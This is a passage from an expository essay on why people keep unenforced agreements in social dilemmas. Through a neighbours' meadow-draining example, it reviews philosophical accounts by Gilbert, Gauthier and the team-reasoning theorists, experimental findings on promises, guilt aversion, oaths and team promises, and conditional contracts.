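People may also copy bad examples more than good ones. Bicchieri, Dimant and colleagues (2022), in *Social proximity and the erosion of norm compliance*, found that compliance fell quickly because participants copied the violations they saw and ignored the compliance. When participants were socially closer to their peers, they copied both, and the decline stopped. In the traffic-light experiments, rule-breaking was contagious but remained moderate, perhaps because some people follow rules whatever others do. A student newspaper's report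 on the study, The Boar's *One in four people will always follow rules* (2025), puts their share at a quarter. In the ditch example, a few owners who stayed whatever others did would stop the decline before everyone left.

People can also misjudge what others approve of. When a researcher asked landlords in Oregon in the early 1970s whether they would rent to an unmarried couple, all of them said yes, but they estimated that only half of other landlords would. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. It could leave the meadow undrained even if every owner thought that neighbours ought to dig. Each might assume that the others didn't care and so stay at home, which would confirm the others' impression.

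The owners could correct the mistake by saying publicly what they think. Khan argues in *A commitment account of norm externalisation* that someone who publicly declares an action wrong commits to not doing it, because doing it would then damage their reputation. An owner's private judgement can't change what the neighbours expect, though it may change the owner's own motives.

Stating a standard may not be enough to make people cooperate. Fehr and Schurtenberger had groups of four play fifteen rounds of a game in which members could contribute to a common fund. In some groups, members first said how much the others ought to contribute, and everyone learned the average. Members asked for high contributions, but this didn't affect what they gave unless they could also punish each other. Because they said what others should give without promising to give it themselves, the result is weaker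 evidence about pledges than about norms.

### Does the extra term explain anything?

Adding a term to Anna's utility can look like a trick, because whether or not she digs, we can explain her choice by how much she cared about the norm. Fehr and Schurtenberger acknowledge that if researchers are free to call any behaviour a norm, they can explain everything and the theory becomes empty.

Bicchieri and Sontuoso argue that researchers can identify a norm separately from the behaviour. They describe a method by Krupka and Weber, who asked people to rate how socially appropriate an action was and paid those whose rating matched the most common one. Krupka and Weber then used these ratings to predict how other people would divide money with a stranger.

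Researchers can also change people's expectations without changing the payoffs. In a 2009 experiment by Bicchieri and Xiao, which Bicchieri and Sontuoso also describe, people decided how much money to share after learning what earlier participants had done, what they had said one ought to do, or both. Either kind of information changed people's expectations and their choices. But when the two conflicted, only the information about what others had done affected behaviour. This supports Bicchieri's claim that people follow a norm only if they think others do, so approval alone may not sustain a norm.

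These experiments test the conditions in Bicchieri's definition more directly than they test her formula. If Anna digs in the standard dilemma when she is certain that Ben will, the formula implies that her *k* is at least one quarter. The formula then predicts that she will also dig in any other dilemma where she is certain that Ben will and would gain less by not digging than a quarter of what he would lose.

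## Why a rational agent might keep a shared commitment

Guilt can keep Anna digging, but only by making a free day worth less to her. Some philosophers and economists think a rational person might dig even without guilt. Suppose Anna and Ben are in the prisoner's dilemma and agree on Friday to drain the meadow. Nobody will punish them for staying at home, and they will never work together again. On Saturday, if Ben digs, Anna still gets 5 by staying at home and only 4 by digging with him.

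### Gilbert's joint commitment

Gilbert's *Joint Commitment* (2015) starts with decisions people make alone. Sophia decides to have lunch at Cafe Rosso, absent-mindedly walks the other way, and is annoyed with herself when she notices. Gilbert thinks Sophia has made a mistake even if she chose the café on a whim, because a decision gives a person sufficient reason to act on it until she changes her mind. But Sophia can change her mind whenever she likes, so a private decision to dig would not bind Anna for long.

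Two people make a joint commitment when each openly expresses readiness to commit them both, and both know that this has happened. If Bob says "Shall we dance?" and Lily says "Yes! Let's", that is enough to commit them both. Neither can then cancel the commitment alone, unless they have some special understanding. Each also has the standing to demand that the other follow through, and to rebuke the other for failing to. A robber with a gun can order Lily to hand over her money but has no such standing. Someone with this standing can still be wrong to use it. For example, Ben might be wrong to insist that Anna dig while her child is ill.

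*Rationality in collective action* (Gilbert, 2006) applies this idea to the prisoner's dilemma by treating the payoffs as inclinations. On this reading, the 5 means only that Anna feels more inclined to stay at home than to dig. The joint commitment gives her sufficient reason to dig, and she can't remove that reason by changing her mind. If she responds properly to reasons, she digs, though she may still feel inclined to stay at home.

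Gilbert says she uses "rational" in a broader sense than game theorists do. In game theory, a payoff is supposed to include everything that matters to the player. If keeping the commitment matters enough to Anna, staying at home isn't worth 5 to her, and she isn't in a prisoner's dilemma. So Gilbert has described a reason to keep the commitment that the table may leave out, but she hasn't shown that defecting is a mistake in the game theorist's sense. Ben still has to judge whether Anna will act on that reason.

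Tossut (2015), in *On Acting Because of a Joint Commitment*, finds it puzzling that one party can leave a joint commitment with the other's permission, since it seems that nobody would ever ask for permission or grant it. If Anna goes by her own payoffs, she should stay at home without asking, because a request would warn Ben. If she goes by what is best for the pair, she has no reason to leave. Ben has no reason to agree either, because he wants Anna to dig whether he is thinking of himself or of the pair. This reasoning assumes that the payoffs stay the same. People often ask because something has changed, such as a child falling ill, and then digging on Saturday may no longer be best for the pair.

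### Do people who act together owe each other anything?

The philosopher Michael Bratman thinks people can act together without a joint commitment, as long as their individual intentions fit together in the right way. He accepts that they usually owe each other something, but he sees this as an ordinary moral obligation, like those that come from making a promise or encouraging someone to rely on you.

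The two philosophers disagree about a story of Gilbert's, which *Intuitions about Joint Commitment* (Michael and Butterfill, 2022) discusses. Ned and Olive plan to hike to the top of a hill, but on the way up Ned privately decides to go only halfway. They meet Pam, who asks how far they are going, and Olive says that their intention is to hike to the top. Gilbert thinks Olive is right, because Ned can't cancel their intention by himself. Bratman thinks they stopped sharing the intention when Ned changed his mind.

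If Ben secretly decides on Friday night not to dig, Gilbert and Bratman can both say that he has wronged Anna. Their difference matters more when the plan is bad. Gilbert holds that any agreement gives the parties standing to make demands of each other, whatever they agreed to do, although it doesn't settle what they ought to do all things considered. If Anna and Ben had agreed to drain their water into a third neighbour's cellar, then on Gilbert's view Anna could still rebuke Ben for not turning up. But it is hard to see how Ben could have an ordinary moral obligation to help.

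In *Joint Commitment*, a review of Gilbert's book of the same name, Miller describes two strangers in locked hotel rooms. Each can get a chocolate bar if both put a key into a machine in the wall between them. They both know this, but they can't communicate. Miller argues that they act together without owing each other anything, so joint action doesn't require a joint commitment. However, neither stranger gains by holding back the key, so the example doesn't show what people need when they are tempted to defect. Another of Miller's objections is closer to Anna's situation. He thinks an agreement gives people ordinary moral obligations, so a separate, non-moral kind of commitment would add nothing.

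The political philosopher Laura Valentini objects to using joint commitments to explain social norms. Stahl (2024) quotes her example in *Social Norms and Obligation*. If Valentini jumped a queue and someone accused her of violating their joint commitment, she would not know what commitment they meant. Visitors to a foreign country also ought to respect norms they had no part in making. Valentini thinks people should respect such norms because other people are committed to them, and respecting people includes respecting their commitments.

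Stahl agrees about the visitors but argues that members of a group owe each other more. If a family has a norm of calling each other on birthdays, any member can criticise a brother who forgets, even if the birthday wasn't their own. A stranger who felt just as strongly about birthday calls could not complain that he had broken "our norm". To deal with the queue, Stahl drops the requirement that people express readiness, so strangers at a bus stop can be jointly committed to a norm without having agreed to anything. On his definition, a group is jointly committed to a norm if every member believes that people ought to follow it, intends it to serve as a standard, accepts criticism from other members speaking for the group, and feels entitled to criticise them in the same way.

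People often acquire these attitudes by growing up in a community, so Stahl's version explains existing norms better than it explains how two neighbours could bind themselves by Saturday. But Valentini's objections don't count against Gilbert's account of Anna and Ben's case, because Valentini allows that some norms rest on joint commitments, and Anna and Ben have openly made one.

Gilbert also claims that people who act together understand that they have these obligations. Michael and Butterfill tested this by giving each of 92 online participants one of three versions of the hill story. In one version, Ned and Olive have both secretly decided to turn back before they meet Pam. In another, Olive has decided to turn back and Ned is only a stranger on the same path. The participants rated two statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

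| | Plan unchanged | Both have secretly changed their minds | No shared plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olive's statement to Pam was accurate | 4.56 | 2.43 | 2.86 |
| Ned and Olive have a commitment to walk to the top | 4.08 | 2.43 | 2.89 |

If Gilbert were right about what people understand, the first two columns would be the same. Changing Olive's words from "our intention is" to "we will" made little difference. In a third experiment, about a tennis match that neither player could finish alone, participants rated the statement about equally accurate whether or not the players had secretly decided to stop, but they saw less of a commitment when the players had decided to stop. Ratings of obligation hardly varied in any of the experiments.

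The results fit poorly with Gilbert's view, but they don't settle Anna's case, because both people in the stories had changed their minds, whereas Anna still intends to dig. Some participants may also have called Olive's statement inaccurate because she was misleading Pam.

Michael and Butterfill also describe work by Gomez-Lavin and Rachar, whose participants seemed to think that someone leaving a joint activity must tell the others but need not ask permission. Löhr objected that the experimenters had worded the two questions differently, asking whether people "should" tell the others and whether they "have to" ask permission, which may explain the difference. This matters for the meadow because if Ben owes Anna only a warning, their agreement protects her from digging alone but doesn't stop him from pulling out and leaving them both with 2.

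### Gauthier's constrained maximisers

David Gauthier tried to show that keeping agreements is in Anna's own interest. His argument, which *Rational Intention, Rational Action* (Mintoff, 1993) sets out in detail, is about what kind of person it would be best for her to be. A straightforward maximiser always does whatever has the best expected result for them. A constrained maximiser does their part in a cooperative plan if they expect to do better that way than if nobody cooperated.

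In the meadow, a constrained maximiser compares her expected payoff from digging to the 2 she would get if they both stayed at home. Digging gives her 4 if Ben digs and 0 if he doesn't, so she digs if she thinks he is more than 50% likely to dig. A straightforward maximiser compares digging to staying at home herself, which gives her more whatever Ben does, so she never digs.

Suppose first that people can see each other's type, and that constrained maximisers cooperate whenever they meet. If constrained maximisers make up a fraction *r* of the population, each gets 4 from meeting another and 2 from meeting anyone else, for an average of 2 + 2*r*. A straightforward maximiser always gets 2, because nobody cooperates with them. Constrained maximisers therefore do better on average, as long as there is more than one of them.

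Gauthier also considered people who are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their character better than chance but not perfectly. Let *p* be the probability that two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate when they meet. Let *q* be the probability that a constrained maximiser takes a straightforward one for a cooperator and digs alone. Cooperation raises a player's payoff from 2 to 4, being exploited lowers it from 2 to 0, and exploiting someone raises it from 2 to 5. On average, then:

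- a constrained maximiser gets 2 + 2*rp* − 2(1 − *r*)*q*
- a straightforward maximiser gets 2 + 3*rq*

The first is larger if 2*rp* is greater than 3*rq* + 2(1 − *r*)*q*. Dividing both sides by 2*rq* gives the condition

*p*/*q* > 3/2 + (1 − *r*)/*r*

Gauthier used a scale from 0 to 1. Dividing the meadow's payoffs by 5 puts them on that scale, as 0, 0.4, 0.8 and 1, without changing the condition. If half the population is constrained, the condition is that *p* must be more than 2.5 times *q*.

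| Share of constrained maximisers | *p* must be more than |
|---|---|
| 10% | 10.5 times *q* |
| 25% | 4.5 times *q* |
| 50% | 2.5 times *q* |
| 90% | 1.6 times *q* |

Suppose half the population is constrained and constrained maximisers recognise both types equally well. If they judge each person correctly with probability *a*, then *p* is *a*² and *q* is 1 − *a*, and constraint has the higher expected utility if they are right more than about 77 per cent of the time.

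Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, includes accidental exploitation, which this calculation leaves out. One constrained maximiser may recognise another and dig, while the other misjudges her and stays at home. In the meadow this slightly helps Gauthier's case, because the pair get 5 between them rather than the 4 they would get if both stayed at home, so the accuracy they need falls to about 74 per cent.

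Franssen nevertheless thinks the argument works only for one person joining a population of people who follow fixed rules. If everyone else is also choosing what kind of person to be, Anna can't take *r* as given. If *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.2, a person does better by being constrained only if more than 29 per cent of people are, so people choosing their characters would face another stag hunt.

Mintoff points out a further problem. Even if everyone's character is visible, two constrained maximisers can both stay at home because each will dig only if the other does. Defining constrained maximisers as people who cooperate with other constrained maximisers would be circular. Richmond Campbell suggested that they should instead look for someone who would cooperate if the other person cooperated first. A shared commitment could also help. If Anna and Ben each believe that the other is constrained,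 their agreement gives each a reason to expect the other to dig.

Perhaps the hardest problem for Gauthier is that having a disposition is different from acting on it. By Saturday morning Ben has judged Anna trustworthy and left for the meadow. She has already benefited from being trustworthy, and would now do better by staying at home. A bad temper can be useful, because people take care not to provoke you, but that doesn't make every outburst sensible. Gauthier's answer is that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that it is rational to have. His critics judge each act separately. Both sides agree about what Anna gains by being trustworthy and what she loses by digging, so these gains and losses can't settle the argument.

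If Anna can't stay at home once she has this disposition, she makes no choice on Saturday that could be criticised. If she still can, Ben should have been less sure that she wouldn't. The problem is less serious for agents that can set their future behaviour in advance and let others inspect it, such as computer programs that read each other's code.

### Asking what "we" should do

The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden suggested that Anna might start from a different question. Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, explain that someone reasoning as an individual asks what she wants and how to get it, given what she expects others to do, while a team reasoner asks what "we" want and then what she should do to play her part. If Anna and Ben judge outcomes for the pair by adding up their payoffs, they should both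 dig, because the total is 8 if both dig, 5 if only one does and 4 if neither does.

Anna could reason in this way without being especially kind to Ben. In the stag hunt, the totals are 8 if both dig, 3 if one digs and 4 if neither does. If Anna and Ben each cared only about the total but reasoned as individuals, they could still both stay home, because either one would lower the total from 4 to 3 by digging alone. Team reasoners compare the combinations and choose the one worth 8. The difference between caring about the total and team reasoning matters less in the prisoner's dilemma, where digging always raises the total, so anyone who cared equally about both payoffs would dig.

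Some of the evidence for team reasoning comes from an even simpler game. Two players get 2 each if both choose "high", 1 each if both choose "low", and nothing if they choose differently. Gold and Colman report that almost everyone chooses high, although standard game theory gives neither player a reason to expect the other to. But people might also choose high because it stands out, or because it is the better bet if they have no idea what the other will do. Gold and Colman argue that neither reason makes the choice rational, but either could still explain why people make it.

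Bacharach also allowed for doubt about whether the other person is reasoning as part of the team. Suppose each neighbour does so with some probability and otherwise stays at home. Team reasoners who still want the highest total should dig in the stag hunt when that probability is above one third, which is half the confidence an individual needs. In the prisoner's dilemma they should dig however low the probability is, since even one person digging alone raises the total from 4 to 5, but this leaves Anna open to exploitation. Sugden's version protects her better, because she does her part only if she has reason to think that Ben will do his.

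Anna still needs some reason to think of herself and Ben as "we". As Tossut explains, Bacharach thought that people do this involuntarily when they notice that they have a common interest and need each other's help. The more competitive a game is, the less likely they are to think this way, so the temptation to defect in a prisoner's dilemma discourages it.

If people shift to thinking as a group involuntarily, a commitment can't produce that shift in the way that a promise creates an obligation. Tossut admits that it isn't clear where commitment enters Bacharach's theory, and suggests that people may decide to commit themselves when the situation alone isn't enough to make them think as a group. Saying "Let's drain the meadow" might also help by drawing attention to what the neighbours have in common, but that is a guess about psychology.

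Gold and Colman doubt that anyone can show it is rational to identify with a group, and think a moral argument is more promising. The meadow example shows why, since Anna does best for herself if Ben thinks as a team member and she doesn't. She could instead ask which way of thinking is best for the pair, but then she is already thinking as a member of it. Even after working out that they should both dig, she can go back to asking what is best for her, and nothing in the payoffs rules this out.

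### How the three answers differ

Gilbert, Gauthier and the team reasoning theorists make different assumptions about what Anna can know, how she thinks of herself and what moves her.

| | What Anna needs to know about Ben | How she thinks of herself | Why she digs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gilbert | That he has openly committed himself with her | As a party to a joint decision | She has a reason that she can't cancel alone |
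| Gauthier | Whether he is likely to cooperate with her | As an individual with her own interests | It pays to be someone who keeps agreements |
| Team reasoning | How likely he is to think as a team member | As part of a pair | It is her part in what is best for them both |

Gilbert's account requires the least transparency, since Ben's words are enough to create the commitment, although Anna may still wonder whether he will honour it. Gauthier's requires the most, but it doesn't require Anna to care about anyone except herself. In Gilbert's account, Anna's reason to dig comes from the agreement. A constrained maximiser or a team reasoner might dig without an agreement if she already expected Ben to dig too.

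The answers also differ if Ben announces on Friday evening that he is staying at home. Gilbert would say that the commitment still stands and that Anna can demand that he dig. A constrained maximiser in Anna's place would stay at home because she no longer expects Ben to cooperate, and so would a team reasoner of Sugden's kind. On Bacharach's version of team reasoning, Anna should go and dig alone if she still thinks of the two of them as a team and adds up their payoffs.

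## What experiments with promises and group pledges have found

Gilbert, Gauthier and the team reasoning theorists give Anna reasons to keep an agreement that nobody enforces, but they don't predict how often people act on such reasons. Psychologists and economists have studied this since the late 1950s. They usually have strangers play a social dilemma, which is a prisoner's dilemma or a similar game with more players. They let some players talk before choosing and compare their choices with those of players who can't talk. Players usually choose in private, and nobody has to do what they said they would.

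### How much talking helps

*Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Sally, 1995) reviewed 35 years of these experiments and found that predictions based on pure self-interest were usually poor. They were least accurate about the effect of language, which should make no difference to people who care only about their own earnings.

*Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, 2010) combined 45 estimates of how communication affects cooperation. On average, communication raised cooperation by 1.01 standard deviations, a large effect by psychologists' usual standards. If cooperation follows a bell curve, the average person who could communicate cooperated more than about 84 per cent of those who could not. The effect was 1.21 standard deviations for face-to-face discussion and 0.46 for written messages.

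Communication also helped more in large groups than in small ones. This is a little surprising, because in the stag hunt each extra member makes it harder to be sure that everyone will cooperate. Perhaps discussion helps large groups more because they cooperate so little without it.

These averages cover all kinds of communication, not just promises. People who talk can also work out which plan is best, come to like each other, or remind each other what is fair. To measure the effect of promises, experimenters had to separate them from the rest of the conversation.

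### Promises or group feeling

Discussion might increase cooperation by making people care more about the group or by leading them to commit to cooperating. *Communication, commitment, and cooperation in social dilemmas* (Kerr and Kaufman-Gilliland, 1994) tested these explanations with 441 female undergraduates, varying whether groups could talk and how much a cooperative act helped the group. People who cooperate because they care about the group should be more willing to do so when it helps the group more, whereas people who cooperate because they gave their word should do so regardless of how much it helps.

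Kerr and Kaufman-Gilliland found that discussion increased cooperation about as much when cooperating did little good as when it did a lot, which supports commitment as the explanation. They also found more direct evidence that members made commitments and honoured them. The first finding is a little hard to reconcile with Bicchieri's formula, in which people's reluctance to break a norm grows with the harm to others, and fits better with a fixed dislike of breaking one's word.

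Bicchieri (2002), in *Covenants without Swords*, also doubts that group identity explains the effect, but she thinks discussion works by activating social norms. *Encouraging cooperation* provides some support for this. Its participants discussed something unrelated before playing a prisoner's dilemma, so they had no occasion to make promises about the game. Sorting people into groups alone had a fairly weak effect, but discussing an unrelated task that required coordination and had real consequences brought cooperative norms to mind and raised cooperation. So commitment is probably not the whole explanation. Meleady, Hopthrow and Crisp (2013), in *The Group Discussion Effect*, called the research on causes inconclusive and proposed a model that combines several causes.

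People can also commit themselves without using the word "promise". Pavitt (2018), in *The Path to Cooperative Action during Group Social Dilemmas*, describes his own studies of groups that repeatedly drew points from a shared pool that slowly refilled. Almost all the groups agreed to take roughly equal amounts, and very few members broke the agreement. Members seldom said outright that they agreed, and more often showed it by repeating or clarifying the plan. Groups did better with a specific plan, such as taking five points each round, than with a general one, such as taking a small amount. Gilbert would count these agreements as joint commitments, since she requires only that people openly express readiness. But the games were repeated, so members also had a selfish reason to keep the pool from running out.

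### When everyone in the group promises

John Orbell, Alphons van de Kragt and Robyn Dawes examined in 1988 what happens when some members of a group promise and others stay silent, and they returned to promises among many people in 1990. In their experiments, promises were associated with higher cooperation only in groups where every member had promised, and made little difference in other groups.

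Gilbert's theory could explain this finding, because it holds that there is no joint commitment until everyone has expressed readiness. A simpler possible explanation is that people keep their promises only if they expect others to cooperate, and a single silent member makes them doubt that others will. The experimenters also didn't decide which groups would be unanimous, so the unanimous groups may have consisted of people who were going to cooperate anyway.

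If unanimity does matter, it is hard to achieve. Suppose each person independently promises 79 per cent of the time, which is how often people's messages contained a promise in an experiment described below. Two people would both promise 62 per cent of the time, but six people would all promise only 24 per cent of the time. Unanimity should be more likely in a real discussion, since people who have promised can press the others to do the same.

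### Guilt about disappointing someone

Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, proposed that people keep promises to avoid feeling guilty about letting others down, a motive they call guilt aversion. In their account, the more you think someone expects of you, the guiltier you feel about disappointing them, and making a promise raises what you think they expect.

An experiment at the University of California, Santa Barbara, tested the idea with a game for two players, a truster and a trustee. The truster can end the game at once, in which case each gets $5. Otherwise the trustee chooses whether to defect or cooperate. If the trustee defects, the trustee gets $14 and the truster gets nothing. If the trustee cooperates, the trustee gets $10, and the truster has a five-in-six chance of getting $12 and otherwise gets nothing, for an average of $10. A truster who ends up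 with nothing therefore can't tell whether the trustee defected or the truster was unlucky.

Let *τ* be the trustee's estimate of the probability that the truster assigns to the trustee cooperating. The trustee believes that the truster expects 10*τ* dollars, so defecting would disappoint the truster by that amount. If *γ* is the trustee's sensitivity to guilt, defecting is worth 14 − 10*γτ*. The trustee cooperates if this is less than 10, that is, if *γτ* is more than 0.4. A trustee with a sensitivity of 0.5 would defect if *τ* were 0.6 but cooperate if a promise raised it to 0.9.

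In some sessions, trustees could write the truster any message beforehand. In others, the truster wrote the message, or nobody did. Charness and Dufwenberg also tried a version in which ending the game paid each player $7.

| Payoff from ending the game | Who could write | Truster took the risk | Trustee cooperated | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | Nobody | 56% | 44% | 20% |
| $5 | Trustee | 74% | 67% | 50% |
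| $5 | Truster | 67% | 39% | 26% |
| $7 | Nobody | 23% | 25% | 8% |
| $7 | Trustee | 47% | 49% | 31% |

Messages from trustees raised cooperation considerably, while messages from trusters had no clear effect. When trustees could write, 79 per cent of those who promised to cooperate did so, compared with 33 per cent of those who didn't promise. Part of that gap must come from trustees who already meant to cooperate being more likely to promise, but that alone would not have raised the trustees' overall cooperation rate from 44 per cent without messages to 67 per cent with them.

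Trusters who believed a promise also gained money on average. With $5 at stake, a truster needed the trustee to cooperate at least half the time to break even, and trustees who promised cooperated 75 per cent of the time. With $7 at stake, the threshold was 70 per cent, and trustees who promised cooperated 83 per cent of the time. Without messages, the average truster lost money by taking the risk in both versions.

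After the players had chosen, Charness and Dufwenberg asked trustees to guess what share of trustees the trusters had expected to cooperate. In the $5 game with messages from trustees, those who cooperated guessed 73 per cent on average and those who defected guessed 45 per cent. Cooperators also made higher guesses in the other versions, as guilt aversion predicts. Charness and Dufwenberg thought a fixed dislike of lying explained less than guilt aversion, because it gives people no reason to cooperate when they have promised nothing. It also doesn't explain why nobody feels guilty about bluffing at poker, where the other players expect it.

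### A duty to the person one promised

The trustees' guesses may not have caused their choices. Someone who has already decided to cooperate may assume that others expected it. Since a promise creates both an obligation and an expectation, comparing people who promised with people who didn't can't show which of the two matters.

Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, designed an experiment to separate them. In Jena, 192 students played eight rounds, never meeting the same person twice. In each round, two students exchanged written messages, and most promised to cooperate. One of them was then randomly assigned to be the chooser, who faced the trustee's decision from the Santa Barbara game, with euros instead of dollars. The other became the recipient and made no decision.

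Before the choosers decided, Vanberg gave half of them a new recipient. These choosers knew about the switch and could read the messages their new recipient had exchanged with someone else. The recipients didn't know whether they had been switched, so a recipient who had received a promise expected as much from a new chooser as from the one who had made it, and the choosers knew that. If people only want to avoid disappointing others, they should keep a promise someone else made as readily as their own.

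They did not. The table covers choosers who had promised to cooperate. The middle column gives what they thought their recipient expected, from 0 (certain defection) to 1 (certain cooperation).

| Recipient | Expectation | Chooser cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| The person the chooser had promised | 0.80 | 73% |
| A new person who had received a promise from someone else | 0.76 | 54% |
| A new person who had received no promise | 0.62 | 52% |

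The difference between 0.80 and 0.76 was not statistically significant, but the difference between 73 and 54 per cent was. Choosers also knew that recipients with a stranger's promise expected more than recipients without one, yet treated them almost the same. Vanberg concluded that people care about keeping their own word. His results also suggest that people feel they owe this to the particular person they made the promise to. Choosers who had promised one person and were then paired with another treated the new partner no better than choosers who had made no promise treated their original partners. In that latter group, 52 per cent of choosers cooperated.

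### Later tests disagree

Ederer and Stremitzer (2017), in *Promises and expectations*, varied what people who had made a promise thought others expected of them, and found that this affected their behaviour. In the experiment, chance could leave trustees with no choice to make. When this was likely, trusters had reason to expect less. The result supports guilt aversion, but it doesn't show that making a promise has no separate effect.

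Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Promises, Expectations & Causation*, tried to test both at once. They repeated Vanberg's experiment with 192 students in Rome, but told players the chance of a switch, which was either 25 or 75 per cent. As expected, recipients relied less on a promise when they knew that a switch was likely.

| Chance of a switch | Kept their own promise to the same person | Cooperated with a new person who had a stranger's promise |
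|---|---|---|
| 25% (recipients expected more) | 51% | 47% |
| 75% (recipients expected less) | 58% | 28% |

Both columns cover choosers who had promised to cooperate. Among people who still faced the person they had promised, higher expectations did not raise cooperation, contrary to what guilt aversion predicts. Their own promise made a big difference when a switch of partner was likely, as Vanberg would predict, but almost none when a switch was unlikely. Expectations did seem to matter to people who faced someone new. Even where cooperation was highest, 42 per cent broke their promise.

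The results were different again when 226 students in Rome played the original Santa Barbara game with switched partners. Only the trustee could write. Trustees who had promised cooperated 74 per cent of the time with the person they had promised, 70 per cent with a new person who had a promise from someone else, and 59 per cent with a new person who had no promise. Expectations mattered, but the trustee's own promise made no clear difference.

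One plausible reason is that Vanberg's students exchanged promises before they knew who would get to choose, so each was in effect saying "I will if you will", whereas a trustee who writes to a truster makes a one-sided promise. If so, Vanberg's result is the better guide to shared commitments, in which people give their word in return for someone else's. But this doesn't explain why Di Bartolomeo and colleagues got Vanberg's result in only one of their two conditions.

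*Cooperation under oath* (Vaz and Shogren, 2023) cites work by Ismayilov and Potters suggesting that promises go with cooperation because cooperative people are more likely to make them. In one of Ismayilov and Potters's experiments, people who could write messages but not mention the game cooperated about as often as people who could write anything. That tendency of cooperative people to promise more doesn't easily explain Vanberg's result, because chance decided which choosers got a new recipient. But it may well explain part of the gap in experiments that merely compare people who promised with people who didn't.

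### Oaths

An experimenter can reduce the sorting problem by asking everyone to make the same commitment. Vaz and Shogren asked one player in each pair to sign a public oath "to help others at all times", a phrase in the Scout Oath, before learning the rules of a prisoner's dilemma. Signing was voluntary, and breaking the oath carried no penalty. About 92 per cent of those asked signed one of the oaths in the study.

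Players under this oath cooperated 23 per cent more when both chose at once. When players took turns, those under oath were 37 per cent more likely to cooperate if they went first, and 53 per cent more likely to return the other's cooperation if they went second. Players who go second already know what the other has done, so the oath can't have changed their behaviour by changing what they expected the other to do. Without the oath, about half of the players who went second would defect whatever the other did, and the oath reduced their number by 60 per cent. Nearly all the change came from people becoming willing to cooperate if the other did. In the meadow example, Anna would find Ben already digging and no longer prefer to go home.

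An oath to tell the truth had no effect on cooperation in the same game, probably because an honest person can still defect in a prisoner's dilemma. A truth-telling oath did help in a coordination game run by Jacquemet and colleagues. Vaz and Shogren also describe an experiment by Hergueux and colleagues in which people contributed to a common fund. An honesty oath led people who usually gave slightly less than others to match them, but it didn't change people who gave nothing. A pledge seems more likely to work if it names the behaviour it is meant to produce.

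The players who had not sworn an oath cooperated no more than usual with players who had. Perhaps they doubted that the oath would work, or were happy to take advantage of it.

### Agreements with and without penalties

In 1992, Elinor Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner compared agreements and penalties in groups that drew on a common resource over many rounds. Some groups could only talk, some could only pay to fine each other, and some could talk once and then impose fines. Talking alone brought groups much closer to the best possible yield, especially if they could talk again between rounds. Fines alone helped less, because members spent much of what they gained on fining each other. Groups that agreed on both a plan and a system of fines came close to the best result and seldom needed to fine anyone.

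Thomas Hobbes wrote that covenants without the sword are but words. The groups that could only talk did better than he would have expected, but they could also see how much the group as a whole had taken and bring it up at the next discussion. Pavitt notes that outside the laboratory, communities that manage their own resources usually also watch each other and enforce limits, and cites Ostrom's example of Spanish farmers whose rules for sharing water were written down in 1435 but were already in use before 1238.

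### Whether organisations would behave the same way

Nearly everyone in these experiments decided alone, but companies and governments make decisions in groups. In *Teams Promise But Do Not Deliver*, Nielsen, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2017) repeated the Santa Barbara game at Ohio State University, with individuals in some sessions and teams of two in others. Team members talked in a private chat, had to agree on each decision, and each received the full payoff.

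| | Individuals | Teams |
|---|---|---|
| Messages that contained a promise | 73% | 78% |
| Trustees cooperated without messages | 26% | 21% |
| Trustees cooperated with messages | 45% | 26% |
| Truster's average return from trusting a promise | $5.50 | $3.20 |

Trusters could take $5 by ending the game. On average, they earned more than that by believing an individual's promise, but not by believing a team's. Teams in the truster's position still believed promises about as readily as individuals did.

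The chats help explain why teams broke their word. Only three of the 40 teams in the trustee's position settled on their message before deciding what to do. The rest decided first and then wrote a message to suit, and Farrell thought promises made in that order deserved the least trust. People in a group can also give each other permission to be selfish. Some members admitted to feeling bad, but their teammates often reassured them. In one chat, a student asked whether hoping for trusting partners made them a bad person, and their teammate replied that they felt the same way and that the money was "worth the guilt". Nielsen and colleagues connect this to earlier prisoner's dilemma experiments, in which communication raised cooperation between individuals but not between groups.

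A company is very different from two students in a chat window. It may have lawyers, a public reputation, and staff who object when it breaks its word. Its promises are also often public, while the teams wrote privately to strangers who would never learn for certain what they had done. These differences should make companies more reliable than the teams, though mostly because breaking a promise would harm them, not because they feel bound by it.

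Stakes are another difference. In the Santa Barbara game, keeping a promise cost the trustee $4 and gave the truster $10 on average. Sally found that, across the older experiments, payoff size did not affect cooperation in the direction self-interest predicts. This is mildly reassuring, but the payoffs were laboratory sums. If people's dislike of breaking a promise is roughly fixed, as Kerr and Kaufman-Gilliland's result suggests, a large enough gain from breaking one will outweigh it.

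Organisations also outlast the people who make promises for them. The choosers in Vanberg's experiment cared about promises they had made themselves, but not about promises a stranger had made. A new chief executive might likewise not feel bound by a predecessor's pledge, unless the organisation has made keeping it part of the job.

However, most of these experiments lasted about an hour, and people met each partner only once, whereas organisations may deal with each other for years. Nielsen and colleagues point to experiments in which teams that played repeatedly were more cautious than individuals at first but became at least as cooperative with experience.

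## Commitments that bind only if others commit too

The promises in most of those experiments weren't binding, so players had to guess who would keep them. Suppose instead that Anna and Ben could sign contracts that neither could break. A contract that required Anna to dig whatever Ben did would let him take advantage of her, so she needs one that requires her to dig only if he has signed it too.

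### Why signing is never worse than refusing

The contract might read, "I will dig on Saturday if we have both signed this by Friday night." If only one of them signs, the contract lapses and the signer, back in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, stays at home. Someone who refuses to sign can still choose to dig. The table gives Anna's payoffs.

| | Ben signs | Ben refuses and stays at home | Ben refuses and digs |
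|---|---|---|---|
| **Anna signs** | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| **Anna refuses and stays at home** | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| **Anna refuses and digs** | 0 | 0 | 4 |

In every column, signing gives Anna at least as much as either alternative, and if Ben signs, it gives her 2 more than staying at home without signing. Game theorists call such a choice weakly dominant. Signing is also weakly dominant for Ben, so both signing is an equilibrium. Unlike in a stag hunt, Anna doesn't have to estimate how trustworthy Ben is, because she can't end up digging alone if she signs. She also can't take advantage of him, because his obligation lapses if she refuses to sign.

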